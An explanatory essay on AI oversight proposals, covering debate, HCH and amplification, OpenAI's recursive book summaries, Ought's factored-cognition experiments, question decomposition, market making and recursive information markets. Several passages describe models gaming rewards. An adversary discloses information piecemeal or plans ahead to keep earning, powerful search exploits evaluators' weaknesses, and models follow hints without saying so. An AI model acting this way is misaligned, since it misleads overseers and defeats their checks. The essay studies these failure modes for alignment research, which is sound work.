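A debate judge doesn't have to find the decomposition herself. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, a new prime. A judge who could never have invented this proof can still check a disputed step in it. In HCH, somebody has to think of multiplying the primes and adding 1, and a person who has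 only just learned what a prime is may never do so.

One can make this difference precise for an idealised debate in which one debater gives the argument and the other picks a part of it to challenge. Consider a collection that starts with all the claims the judge can verify directly. Every claim that follows from a few claims in the collection is added to it, as long as she can also verify that it follows, and this step is repeated indefinitely. If both debaters play perfectly, an honest debater can defend exactly the claims that eventually enter the collection. Only the debater has to be able to find the argument, and the judge looks at only one leaf. This result covers only honest debaters, and a dishonest one might also have a way to win.

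HCH has no equivalent guarantee, because the tree depends on which subquestions the people in it think to ask. Suppose a question has 10,000 plausible decompositions, and only one leads to leaves a person can answer. Someone with time to try 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it, even if the argument would look simple to a debate judge.

Real people don't choose questions at random. They ask better ones as they come to understand a problem, but this takes many rounds of asking questions and absorbing the answers. If each answer increased someone's understanding by a tenth, she would understand 2.6 times as much after 10 answers and nearly 14,000 times as much after 100. These figures are made up, but they illustrate why a researcher who works on a problem for years may get further than a person with an hour, even one whose copies answer every subquestion correctly. The person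 with an hour can ask a copy what to ask next, but to get useful advice she first has to write down everything she has understood so far, and the copy has to absorb it within its own hour.

A very large tree might make up for this by brute force. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree of 100 levels contains about 10^30 people. Training would take only about 100 rounds if each round added one level perfectly, or 10,000 if it were a hundred times less efficient. Each of the 10,000 decompositions could go to a different branch, with almost all of the people left over. So we can't infer much about what the whole tree could do from the limits of one person with an hour.

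But somebody still has to recognise the right decomposition when a branch finds it. If people wrongly accept one bad decomposition in a thousand, about ten bad ones will get through along with the good one. Christiano raised a more worrying version of this problem in the discussion of AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A powerful search may find a proposal that exploits a weakness in the people evaluating it. He said that many more people could work on the evaluation than on the search, but left open whether this would make the evaluation secure.

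The brute-force reply is also more convincing for HCH than for a real model trained to imitate it. A model can't do as much reasoning as 10^30 people, so it can match the tree's answer only if it learns a method that takes far less computation, and there may be no such method for a blind search.

### Facts and expertise

Copies of one person all have the same gaps in their knowledge. If she has never heard of INR, the measure of blood clotting in the malpractice example, a trillion copies of her won't know what a reading of 6.2 means either. Some of them could work out a great deal about the patient from other facts, but somebody has to look up what the reading means. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the program could always look up what it needed, because the correct answers to certain basic questions came directly from the data instead of from the model.

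Yudkowsky's general complaint about amplification was that he couldn't see any concrete version in which all the parts worked together. In the discussion of his post, a commenter doubted whether many short-lived people could replace a scientist who has spent years absorbing a field. Christiano accepted that some skills may exist only in a trained brain, where nobody can extract them by asking small questions. The tree would have to learn such a skill from scratch. If the skill depended on facts about the world, the tree would also need contact with the world.

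He didn't consider this a failure, because he had never expected amplification to supply empirical knowledge without such contact. Its purpose was to find a good way to handle data as they came in. The important question for him was whether a large enough group of people who had never trained for a task could still learn to do it from the data, to any level of sophistication.

A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans may be able to spot a tumour without being able to say how. On Christiano's view, we shouldn't expect a tree of people without her training to match her skill just by thinking hard. They would need the scans and their diagnoses, and would have to work out which features matter. Barnes and Christiano later found that debate has trouble with the same kind of knowledge, because no debater can quote it. Amplification at least gives the tree a way to use the scans, but somebody must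 provide them, and the people must be able to learn from them in small pieces.

The person higher up may also be unable to judge the answers she gets back. Suppose she asks about a drug interaction, and a branch of the tree spends a thousand hours on pharmacology textbooks before replying with a paragraph. She hasn't read the textbooks, and if she can't tell a correct paragraph from a well-written but wrong one, she probably can't tell which of two reviewers is competent to check it either. If she asks another copy to choose the reviewer, she then has to judge that copy's choice. Managers in large organisations often face this problem when they hire specialists in fields they don't understand.

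Defenders of HCH can reply that the tree has advantages over an ordinary organisation. The copies all want the same thing, so none of them gains by bluffing. The tree also doesn't have to be efficient, so it can spend nearly all its effort on checking, with many branches answering the same question separately and criticising one another's work. This should catch careless errors, but it is less likely to catch a misconception the person started with, because every branch consists of copies of her. If the developers replaced her with a hand-picked team of pharmacologists, doctors and statisticians, shared misconceptions would be rarer, but the procedure would then rely on expertise the team already had.

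## Summarising books and checking arguments piece by piece

Nobody can assemble HCH, but several groups have tried giving people or models one small piece of a larger task at a time. In the biggest trial, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A person normally has to read a novel before they can judge a summary of it. OpenAI paid labellers to write and compare summaries, and they needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. In the time they spent on about 100,000 small tasks, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

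### A tree of passages and summaries

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 450 words, and the model summarised each passage in at most about 100 words. The program then joined neighbouring summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised each joined text. After about three rounds, one summary of the whole book remained. The program made every split by the same rule, so nobody had to work out how to divide the task, which the people in HCH must do.

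Labellers trained the model on one of these small tasks at a time. At a leaf of the tree, a labeller read the passage and some summaries of what came before it. She then either wrote a summary or picked the better of two that the model had written. Reading took about two and a half minutes, writing four, and comparing one and a half. Higher up, she read the joined summaries instead of the book.

Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge a summary against the text the model had received, not against the part of the book behind it. A labeller therefore always had the facts she needed for this task, and she needed no specialist knowledge. But she could correctly give full marks to a faithful summary of earlier summaries that were wrong. Wu and colleagues would have preferred her to judge against the book, rereading the original whenever the earlier summaries confused her. They decided against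 this partly because GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once, and partly because it would have made the labellers' job harder.

To test the finished summaries, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Each wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and the other labeller's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a human-written summary according to OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Another 15% or so scored 5. On average, the model did much worse than people. Its whole-book summaries also scored well below its work on any of the separate steps, so high scores on the steps did not guarantee a good summary of the book. Wu and colleagues attributed this gap to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

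### What the passage left out

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only the same passage would have no reason to object unless she knew the novel. Summaries of earlier passages are supposed to supply the missing context, but this works only if one of them mentions the dance.

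GPT-3 sometimes filled gaps in a passage with details from its training data. One summary used the fact that Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars* is Leia, although the passage didn't mention it. Another put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into a summary of the prequel, where they never appear. A labeller who has only the passage can't tell whether such details are correct.

A passage can also contain a fact without any sign that it matters. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, in which an early detail may matter only much later, and stories in which love or resentment builds up through hints too slight for a chapter summary. If each level of summary keeps a particular hint half the time, the hint survives four levels only one time in sixteen. Even major subjects got lost, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

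A small side test suggests how much of this loss was avoidable. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and judged that the model's final summaries correctly answered 10 of them. When they ran the trees again with the question added at every step, the number rose to 29. The passages were the same both times, so for many questions the model had dropped an answer that was in the text because it didn't know what to look for. The figures are rough, since the researchers marked the answers themselves and a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to a different text. Adding the question also means running through the whole book again for each new one.

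The labellers complained most often that the model mixed up characters and credited one with another's actions. It is hard to tell whether missing facts or weak reasoning caused these errors. Identifying "she" may require an earlier page, but the model also made mistakes with long dialogues. The six nonfiction books among the 40 all ranked in the top eleven, perhaps because their passages depend less on keeping track of people.

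Labellers also agreed with one another less often when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest this is one reason training on the whole tree worked no better than training on just the opening passages of each book and the first summary that joined them.

### Short turns and short texts

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, used people for the whole tree. *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". In a talk about the project, Ought (2018) proposed giving each person a question and a short time, such as 15 minutes, to answer it or ask subquestions. Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people usually solve by learning concepts over a long period. For example, someone who opens a mathematics textbook halfway through has all the necessary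 facts in the first half but can't absorb them in 15 minutes.

Ought had a milder form of this difficulty in autumn 2018, when it had people solve programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to the next. The groups solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document, and made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The facts were in the document either way, so dividing the work well made up for the lack of time. The organisers couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused most of the difficulty.

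At first, Ought also had people split up tasks and combine the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any task complex enough to be interesting required an extremely large tree of subtasks. Ought therefore switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' existing answers, reasoning that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge decided which of two experts had correctly answered a question, such as what a critic thinks of an album. She could read at most 650 characters (about 100 words), so she never saw the whole review. One expert was honest and the other tried to trick her, but neither could invent quotations. She could ask up to six questions. For each one, a different judge with the same reading limit decided which expert had answered honestly, and could also ask further questions.

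By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped people would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played, but many strategies fitted only these particular rules and reviews, and Ought's own staff also struggled to find good ones. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then had the experts agree to pursue only one branch of the tree, much as in debate. Since the experts could quote any part of the review, the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of method knowledge. Some mistakes were just careless, and Ought planned to have several people do each task and vote.

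### One step of an argument at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert divided up the question instead of the judges. The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert could add quotations to undermine any step. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true.

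A judge deciding whether quotations from a review supported a subclaim read up to 200 characters for the subclaim and 200 against it. The full review could be up to 5,000 characters long. A judge deciding whether the subclaims supported the main claim was told to assume the subclaims were true, and read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

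At least four people judged each step, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates after seeing the data. The table shows the results when Ought accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
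| Subclaims and quotations, step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The quotations evidently gave the judges some of the facts they lacked, since they were right about only 20 of 51 claims when they had to guess from the claim alone. But the step-by-step method still rejected more than half of the true claims, and Ought couldn't tell whether it was any better than showing a few quotations for the main claim. The result also depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates. Under a less finely tuned rule, which rejected a step if roughly a quarter of its judges put it below 50%, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

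Every step had to pass, so one mistaken judgment could cause a sound argument to be rejected, as in the physics debates. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, usually giving even false claims a probability above 50%.

Ought then looked for the causes of the mistakes under the less finely tuned rule, where judges had accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, they overlooked that the argument contained no evidence for part of a claim. Ought also considered a step too complex in eight cases, and seven cases had both problems. In one of them, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims included the reviewer's excitement about the film spreading, but not that its politics was the reason. The judge could have spotted the gap from the text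 in front of her, but the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed him only quotations.

In three of the nine cases, the quotations were ambiguous or figurative. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could also describe immature adults. The judge did not know that one of them is a college graduate. This emerges elsewhere in the review, but the opposing expert had trouble fitting such evidence into a short quotation.

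The judges also rejected twelve true claims. In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may show that he likes a film by describing it warmly for a whole paragraph, without commenting much on its quality in any single sentence. In eight cases, the experts had contributed substantially to the error by choosing an unclear claim or building a poor argument. Some of these judges may have been right to reject the claim, given the argument and evidence they saw.

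### Models that answer subquestions separately

Language models can break a question into parts much faster than people can. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model can split this into subquestions about what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. In the strictest version of the method, the model answered each subquestion in a fresh session that didn't contain the original question, then used the answers to choose between the options.

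Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single session. They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, that is, whether it reflected how the model reached its answer. If somebody inserts mistakes into the reasoning and the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. A model may also follow a hint in the question, such as an answer the user suggests, without mentioning the hint in its reasoning.

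| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Accuracy lost to misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6 | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one session | 85.6% | 28.7 | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate sessions | 81.8% | 33.6 | 3.6 points |

Answering the subquestions in separate sessions was about four percentage points less accurate than answering them together. The model had the same general knowledge in every session, so the drop probably comes from not seeing the original question and the other answers. Using separate sessions was still more accurate than showing the model some worked examples and having it answer without writing out its reasoning, which scored 79.7%.

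The missing context also has a benefit, because a session that never sees a misleading hint can't be swayed by it. But in Wu and colleagues' test with book questions, the model found more answers when every step included the question. The designer of a decomposition therefore has to choose between telling the person at a leaf what her answer is for and protecting her from any bias that comes with the question.

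Faithfulness is worth some loss of accuracy to a judge who checks the pieces. She learns little by confirming the size of a Great Dane if the model's answer doesn't depend on that figure. But when the answer does depend on the pieces, an error in one of them is more likely to make the answer wrong.

EleutherAI, a group of researchers who study language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, where each step contains all the information needed to solve it. When GPT-3 wrote out each step of a simple nested calculation, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. About 80% of the individual steps were wrong at that depth, even excluding badly formed responses. The decomposition was also correct, so GPT-3 must have failed because it couldn't carry out the steps reliably.

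EleutherAI also sent GPT-3 separate queries for problems that branch into several parts. Accuracy was 22% with one level and 0.9% with three. These figures are harder to interpret because the published sample prompt contains mistakes, including a worked example that gives the value of a function as 5 when its formula gives 44. On harder word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored 21% to 22%, barely above chance. EleutherAI suspected that its examples did not explain the difficult steps.

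### How much each gap contributed

Ought's counts are the closest to a breakdown of why judges made mistakes, although its staff assigned the causes by reading the arguments and could list several for one mistake. Weak reasoning about a single step played a part in nearly all of the cases where judges accepted false claims, and evidence that needed more context played a part in about a third. When judges rejected true claims, the causes had more to do with how the experts had divided the argument and what they could fit into it. Ought had asked the experts for claims that suited short arguments, so evidence that couldn't fit into the pieces was probably rarer than it would be with claims chosen at random.

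Wu and colleagues' program split books by length and position, regardless of the story. They don't tally errors by cause, but the *Pride and Prejudice* passage did lack the deciding fact. On the 100 questions, by contrast, the near tripling came from telling the model what to look for, which improves how the task is divided but adds nothing to the passages. So some errors that look like missing information higher in the tree began with a badly chosen question at the bottom.

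Better models should help most with weak reasoning. GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't show what current models can do, and many of them can now process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to work from isolated passages. A labeller still can't read a novel in a few minutes. A model that has read all of it could choose which pages to show her, and would probably include the dance, but she would have to trust the model about every page it left out.

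## Market making: stating a belief after the arguments

In amplification, the judge has to think of the subquestions herself. In market making she doesn't, because a model generates the arguments for her, as in debate. But she has to state what she believes rather than who argued better, and her belief has to be right.

### A predictor and an adversary

*AI safety via market making* proposes using two models, a predictor (which Hubinger calls M) and an adversary (Adv). For a yes-or-no question, the predictor first gives the probability that the judge will say yes at the end. The adversary then writes an argument, and the predictor reads it and updates its probability. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing or they reach a round limit. The judge then reads all the arguments and states her probability that the answer is yes.

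Suppose the question is whether a surgeon committed malpractice, and the predictor starts at 30%. The adversary points out that the surgeon never ordered a second scan, and the prediction rises to 70%. It then points out that the guidelines didn't call for one, and the prediction falls to 45%. No other argument the adversary can find moves the prediction, so the judge reads both arguments and says 45%. The adversary's reward for each argument is how far it moved the prediction, 40 percentage points and then 25. The predictor's score depends on how close each prediction came to the judge's 45%, so it is penalized for the first two and learns to start closer to 45% next time.

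The judge only states her belief, which the predictor learns to forecast. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which ideally forecasts immediately what the judge would have believed after hearing everything relevant. For questions with more than two possible answers, the predictor gives a probability for each text the judge might write as her final answer.

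Market making is named after prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a trader can raise the probability of "yes" to 60%. She buys 250 shares for $100 and then raises the probability, which makes them worth $150 on average. If she could lower the probability to 20% instead, she would spend the $100 on "no" shares at 60 cents and gain about $33 on average. She profits whenever she can move the probability away from the price, so if the price is stable, she probably has no such move left. In market making, the prediction is the price, and arguments move it.

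*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes market making as a variant of debate and treats a stable prediction as a sign that the answer accounts for every argument the adversary could present. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over debate, which considers only the best arguments for the two most convincing answers. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, because the judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Hubinger acknowledges this problem and hopes that cross-examination will help. The adversary could question a saved copy of itself from an earlier round, and would earn a reward for exposing a lie because that would change the prediction. The judge would still have to recognise the lie once the adversary pointed it out.

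Some questions may also need more than a few rounds of argument. A commenter on the proposal imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this in the centuries since and still disagree, and no adversary in 1690 could have supplied the evidence from those centuries.

### The right conclusion instead of the better argument

In the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that reaching the right conclusion is harder than picking the better of two arguments.

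His example is adding up a list of numbers when each argument can only state the sum of two numbers. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, Alice and Bob can keep halving the list, as they did when counting primes. After 10 rounds, the judge has done 10 additions, each checking that two subtotals add up to the claimed total, and she can look up the one number still in dispute.

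In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals, because she can't check the sum of half the list. The adversary therefore has to take her through all 1,023 additions, starting with 512 sums of pairs, then 256 sums of those results, and so on up to the total. If each addition takes her ten seconds, she needs less than two minutes for the debate but nearly three hours for market making. For a list of about a million numbers, she would need just over three minutes for the 20 additions in a debate, but four months of adding without a break in market making.

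Shah concluded that market making corresponds to NP instead of PSPACE. The adversary can help the judge only if it finds an argument short enough for her to check in full, whereas a debate of the same length can settle a question whose full argument is exponentially longer. Developers could let her read much longer transcripts, but training would be more expensive, and if they keep the transcripts short, the trained model can answer fewer questions. Shah expected market making to do slightly worse than this in practice, because the adversary looks for the most persuasive arguments, not the most relevant ones.

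### Citing the predictor's own answers

Hubinger replied that the judge could do only a single addition if the adversary may cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. She must ignore all but two kinds of argument. For a list of one number, she accepts the argument that the sum is that number. For a longer list, she accepts an argument that gives the predictor's most likely answer for each half and adds the two.

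For example, suppose the list is 3, 5, 2 and 7. The predictor answers 8 for the first half and 9 for the second, but 20 for the whole list. The adversary cites the 8 and the 9, and the judge confirms that they add up to 17 and states 17 as her belief. The predictor loses points for answering 20. As long as it keeps giving that answer, the adversary can keep earning a reward by correcting it.

Hubinger proves by induction on the length of the list that the predictor must be right about every list once the adversary has nothing left to gain. If the predictor were wrong about a list with one number, the adversary could point to that number and move the prediction, so the predictor must be right about all such lists. For a longer list, if the predictor is right about all shorter lists, its answers for the two halves are correct, and the only argument the judge accepts gives the correct total.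 If the predictor gave any other total, the adversary could gain by making that argument.

The other 1,022 additions still require work during training. The predictor has to learn to add shorter lists, and the judge has to settle enough questions about those lists for it to learn. Amplification is similar in that its model learns to add four numbers before it learns to add eight. The judge benefits because no single question requires her to do more than one addition.

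### EXP and all decidable problems

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extends this argument from lists to Turing machines, again for a polynomial-time judge and optimal models. The question is now how a computation will end from a given snapshot of the machine. If the next step finishes the computation, the adversary can show this and give the result. Otherwise, it can write out the next snapshot and cite the predictor's answer for it. In both cases, the judge checks only one step. The induction works backwards from the end of the computation. Once the predictor is right about every snapshot, the adversary gets no reward because no argument moves the prediction. The proof still needs the adversary, because the arguments it could make rule out wrong predictions.

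With the pointers of strong HCH, the snapshots can be as large as necessary, and market making can solve the same problems as strong HCH. These are the decidable problems, which form the class R. The largest class anyone had previously shown an alignment proposal to access was NEXP, for debate with cross-examination.

Without pointers, the judge must be able to read every argument in full, and Hubinger's proof reaches EXP. As in the proof for weak HCH, the questions concern only small pieces of the computation. Unlike in that proof, the adversary can find the step at which the machine stops and tell the judge that step's number. The judge gives an empty answer to any question that contains a number too long for her to read, but the proof never needs such a question.

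Shah's NP and Hubinger's EXP apply to different judges. Shah's judge believes only what she has checked, while Hubinger's also believes the predictor's answers to smaller questions. Shah agreed that, in the limit, the second judge could solve any computable problem (the class R) if training didn't break. Another commenter argued that debate could also reach R if the debaters were assumed to answer all smaller questions correctly. Hubinger replied that he proves this about the predictor by induction rather than assuming it. He had tried the same induction for debate, but it failed because debate's guarantee covers only arguments short enough for the judge to follow.

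Hubinger's judge needs very little reasoning depth but a lot of method knowledge. She has to know which kinds of argument to accept and keep ignoring the others, however convincing they sound. For the list, somebody has to realise that halving it produces two easier questions of the same type. For the Turing machine, somebody has to supply the machine's rules. As with HCH, nobody has such rules for a question like comparing transit systems.

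### Predictions that support each other

The induction describes a predictor that has finished training, but the judge must also give feedback during training. Shah worried that the adversary could cite one of the predictor's early mistakes and that the judge would answer as though it were correct, so training would teach the predictor more mistakes. Suppose the predictor misreads 1% of single numbers but makes no other errors. If it builds its answers from the halves as intended, it will use only correct numbers in about one of every 30,000 lists of 1,024 numbers. The judge can correct a misread number when she gets a question about it, but until she has corrected these errors, her feedback on long lists will nearly always be wrong.

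The mistakes in this example eventually lead back to something she can check, but those in another of Shah's examples, from the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, don't. When the question is "what is 8 − 5?", the adversary says 2, because the predictor answers 8 to "what is 2 + 5?" When the question is "what is 2 + 5?", the adversary says 8, because the predictor answers 2 to "what is 8 − 5?" Both answers are wrong, but each follows from the other by correct algebra. In a realistic case, the equations would be too long for the judge to check the answers, though she could still check the algebra.

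Like the "100 + 100" loop in amplification, this loop never reaches a question that somebody answers directly. The predictor also gets a full score for either answer, because its score depends on what the judge believes, and she based her belief on its predictions. In a debate, the opponent can point out a short loop, and penalizing debaters for continuing discourages a long one.

Hubinger's main answer, as with amplification, was that the judge can require every subquestion to be smaller than the question it supports. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice and compared the claim to saying that someone could in theory write down a reward that captures everything they want.

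Hubinger also suggested sometimes training on the subquestions that the adversary cites. This would expose the loop only if the judge eventually reached a question she could answer without citing the predictor. Shah thought this might often happen, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and the predictor is unlikely to be wrong in a way that defeats all of them. He said he would be interested in experiments on this, and Hubinger agreed.

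A third participant thought that correct answers on short lists might lead to correct answers on longer ones. Suppose the last number in a list is 12 and the predictor says the others add up to 143. The adversary can argue that the total is 155, which is easier to follow than an argument that starts with a longer list and subtracts. The judge should find this argument more convincing, but only if she knows that a partly trained predictor is more reliable on short lists. The participant admitted that outside calculation it may not be obvious which questions are simpler.

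The judge could also fail by listening to an argument of the wrong kind. Suppose that 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The adversary tells her that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total is probably about 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest. If the argument changes her belief even slightly, the adversary has a reason to make it.

Hubinger replied that a misleading argument has no lasting effect if a later argument can undo it, because the predictor forecasts the judge's final belief. For example, the adversary could remind her to accept only the two permitted kinds of argument. Shah answered that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit in the transcript. He also pointed out that there may be an argument against every possible answer, including the true one. The predictions might then never settle, and the predictor might give the right answer only some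 of the time.

### Revealing one coin at a time

Shah's coin example shows how partial disclosure can keep changing the prediction. The judge has to say how many of a large number of flipped coins came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but each argument can show her only one. She counts the heads she has seen and adds half the number of coins she hasn't seen.

Suppose that there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and the adversary can make 10 arguments, each revealing one coin. The judge starts with an estimate of 500 heads. Each head raises her estimate by half a coin and each tail lowers it by half a coin, so she always ends up between 495 and 505. If the adversary reveals coins at random, her final estimate will be 500.2 on average. The predictor has access to the true number, but it has to forecast her final estimate, so it starts at 500.2 too. It can't predict which coins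 the adversary will reveal, so each one moves its prediction by about half a coin. The adversary therefore earns a reward every round, although the judge's estimate never gets close to 520.

Shah suspected that a longer transcript might not solve the problem. Suppose the adversary could show the judge every coin. If it always did so, the predictor would give the true number from the start, no argument would move the prediction, and the adversary would earn nothing. It can earn more by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes nothing, because the predictor then cannot predict how much the judge will have seen by the end.

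Hubinger answered that such an adversary isn't myopic. His proposal requires each model to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the current round. An unpredictable adversary does better only because the predictor has learned to expect unpredictability. A myopic adversary looks for the argument that moves the present prediction most, without considering how its own habits shaped that prediction. Hubinger accepted that market making fails without this kind of myopia.

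An older idea, Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, had the same weakness. Grace proposed paying an untrustworthy expert each time their information changes the buyer's mind. Christiano eventually rejected this because an expert who plans ahead can earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger considers the need for myopia an advantage, since he thinks most other proposals need some form of it too. Debate needs models that don't plan beyond the current debate, and checking this means finding out how far ahead a model plans. In market making, developers only have to check whether a model plans ahead at all, which he expects to be easier.

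Rewarding each round separately gives the adversary no reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the adversary won't. Hubinger would therefore use the predictor to help inspect both models' reasoning during training, though he said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this would work. Shah doubted that training would lead to the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data. He thought that training would lead to the truth in amplification, and that debate at least has a proven way to reach optimal play because it is zero-sum.

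Myopia wouldn't help the judge who sees only 10 of 1,000 coins, since her way of estimating keeps her between 495 and 505 whatever the adversary does. But counting heads is the same as adding up a list of 0s and 1s, so with Hubinger's strategy she could add the predictor's counts for the two halves of the coins. Shah acknowledged that some strategy would solve the problem, but he didn't think we could expect the judge to discover one for every question we might want to ask.

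### Experiments without a judge

Neither of the two existing implementations trains the models as Hubinger proposed. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes built a toy version for a course in 2024. It showed that openly available language models can play both parts but left out the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (November 2025) reported results for 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families in *From Competition to Coordination*. Each model played both parts. As predictor, it gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. A copy of it then wrote a one-sentence argument to raise or lower that probability as much as possible, without making up information. Each run ended after 10 predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first prediction to the last for each family,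 in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The averages don't show how widely the results varied between models. Accuracy rose by 20 points for one Qwen model on the justice questions and by 17 points for the largest Llama model on common misconceptions. It rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 22. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefited most because they could follow the arguments and still had room to improve.

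No human or fixed judge takes part in this experiment. In Hubinger's proposal, the predictor forecasts a person's belief, which ties it to human judgment. Here, the model's last prediction counts as the final belief, so the model states its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. Both copies know the same things, and the instructions tell the adversary to act in good faith. The results therefore show that models often improve their answers when a copy of them argues back, but not whether a person would reach the right belief after reading the arguments.

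Even the improvement is hard to attribute to the arguments, because the experiment has no comparison in which the model reconsiders its answer without seeing them. The stopping rule is also loose, since predictions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 count as settled even though the first two give opposite answers. Gho and colleagues say that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't describe the rules of those debates.

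### Rewarding arguments for what they turn out to be worth

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) return to the problem of partial disclosure. They imagine a buyer of information who gives an event a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, but a second fact puts the first in context and lowers it to 20%. If the event were that the surgeon was negligent, the first fact might be that the patient waited two days for a scan, and the second that she missed her first appointment.

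If the buyer pays for information according to how useful it seems when she gets it, the seller earns more by telling her only about the delay. On the usual logarithmic scale, that fact alone seems about seven times as valuable to her as both facts together. She can read everything the seller gives her and still pay too much, because she doesn't know what is missing.

The paper offers one remedy for markets and another for training. In the market remedy, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, an AI assistant reads the information on offer before deciding whether to buy it. The assistant can buy further information to help it decide, a second assistant can inspect that purchase in the same way, and so on to a fixed depth. Each decision can draw on everything bought at the deeper levels. For example, suppose a buyer learns that raw legumes are toxic, and the assistant learns that boiling removes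 the toxins. If the assistant used the second fact only to evaluate the first and didn't pass it on, the buyer would needlessly avoid all legumes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information.

The protocol suits information that sellers can retrieve cheaply, so the paper proposes a separate "marginal value mechanism" for training AI models. This mechanism generalises market making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision. Copies of a model take turns giving the judge information. After each turn, she notes what she would decide if she had to stop there. Once adding information would no longer increase any copy's expected reward, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision. Each copy's reward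 is that improvement minus the cost of its information.

In the malpractice example, the judge's final estimate is 20%. Learning about the delay moved her from 10% to 40%, which is further from 20% than where she started, so the copy that told her about it loses 0.07 points under a base-2 logarithmic score. The copy that told her about the missed appointment gains 0.13. If the first copy had told her both facts, it would have gained 0.06. Market making would have rewarded the first copy for moving the prediction by up to 30 points, but under this score it does better by telling her both facts.

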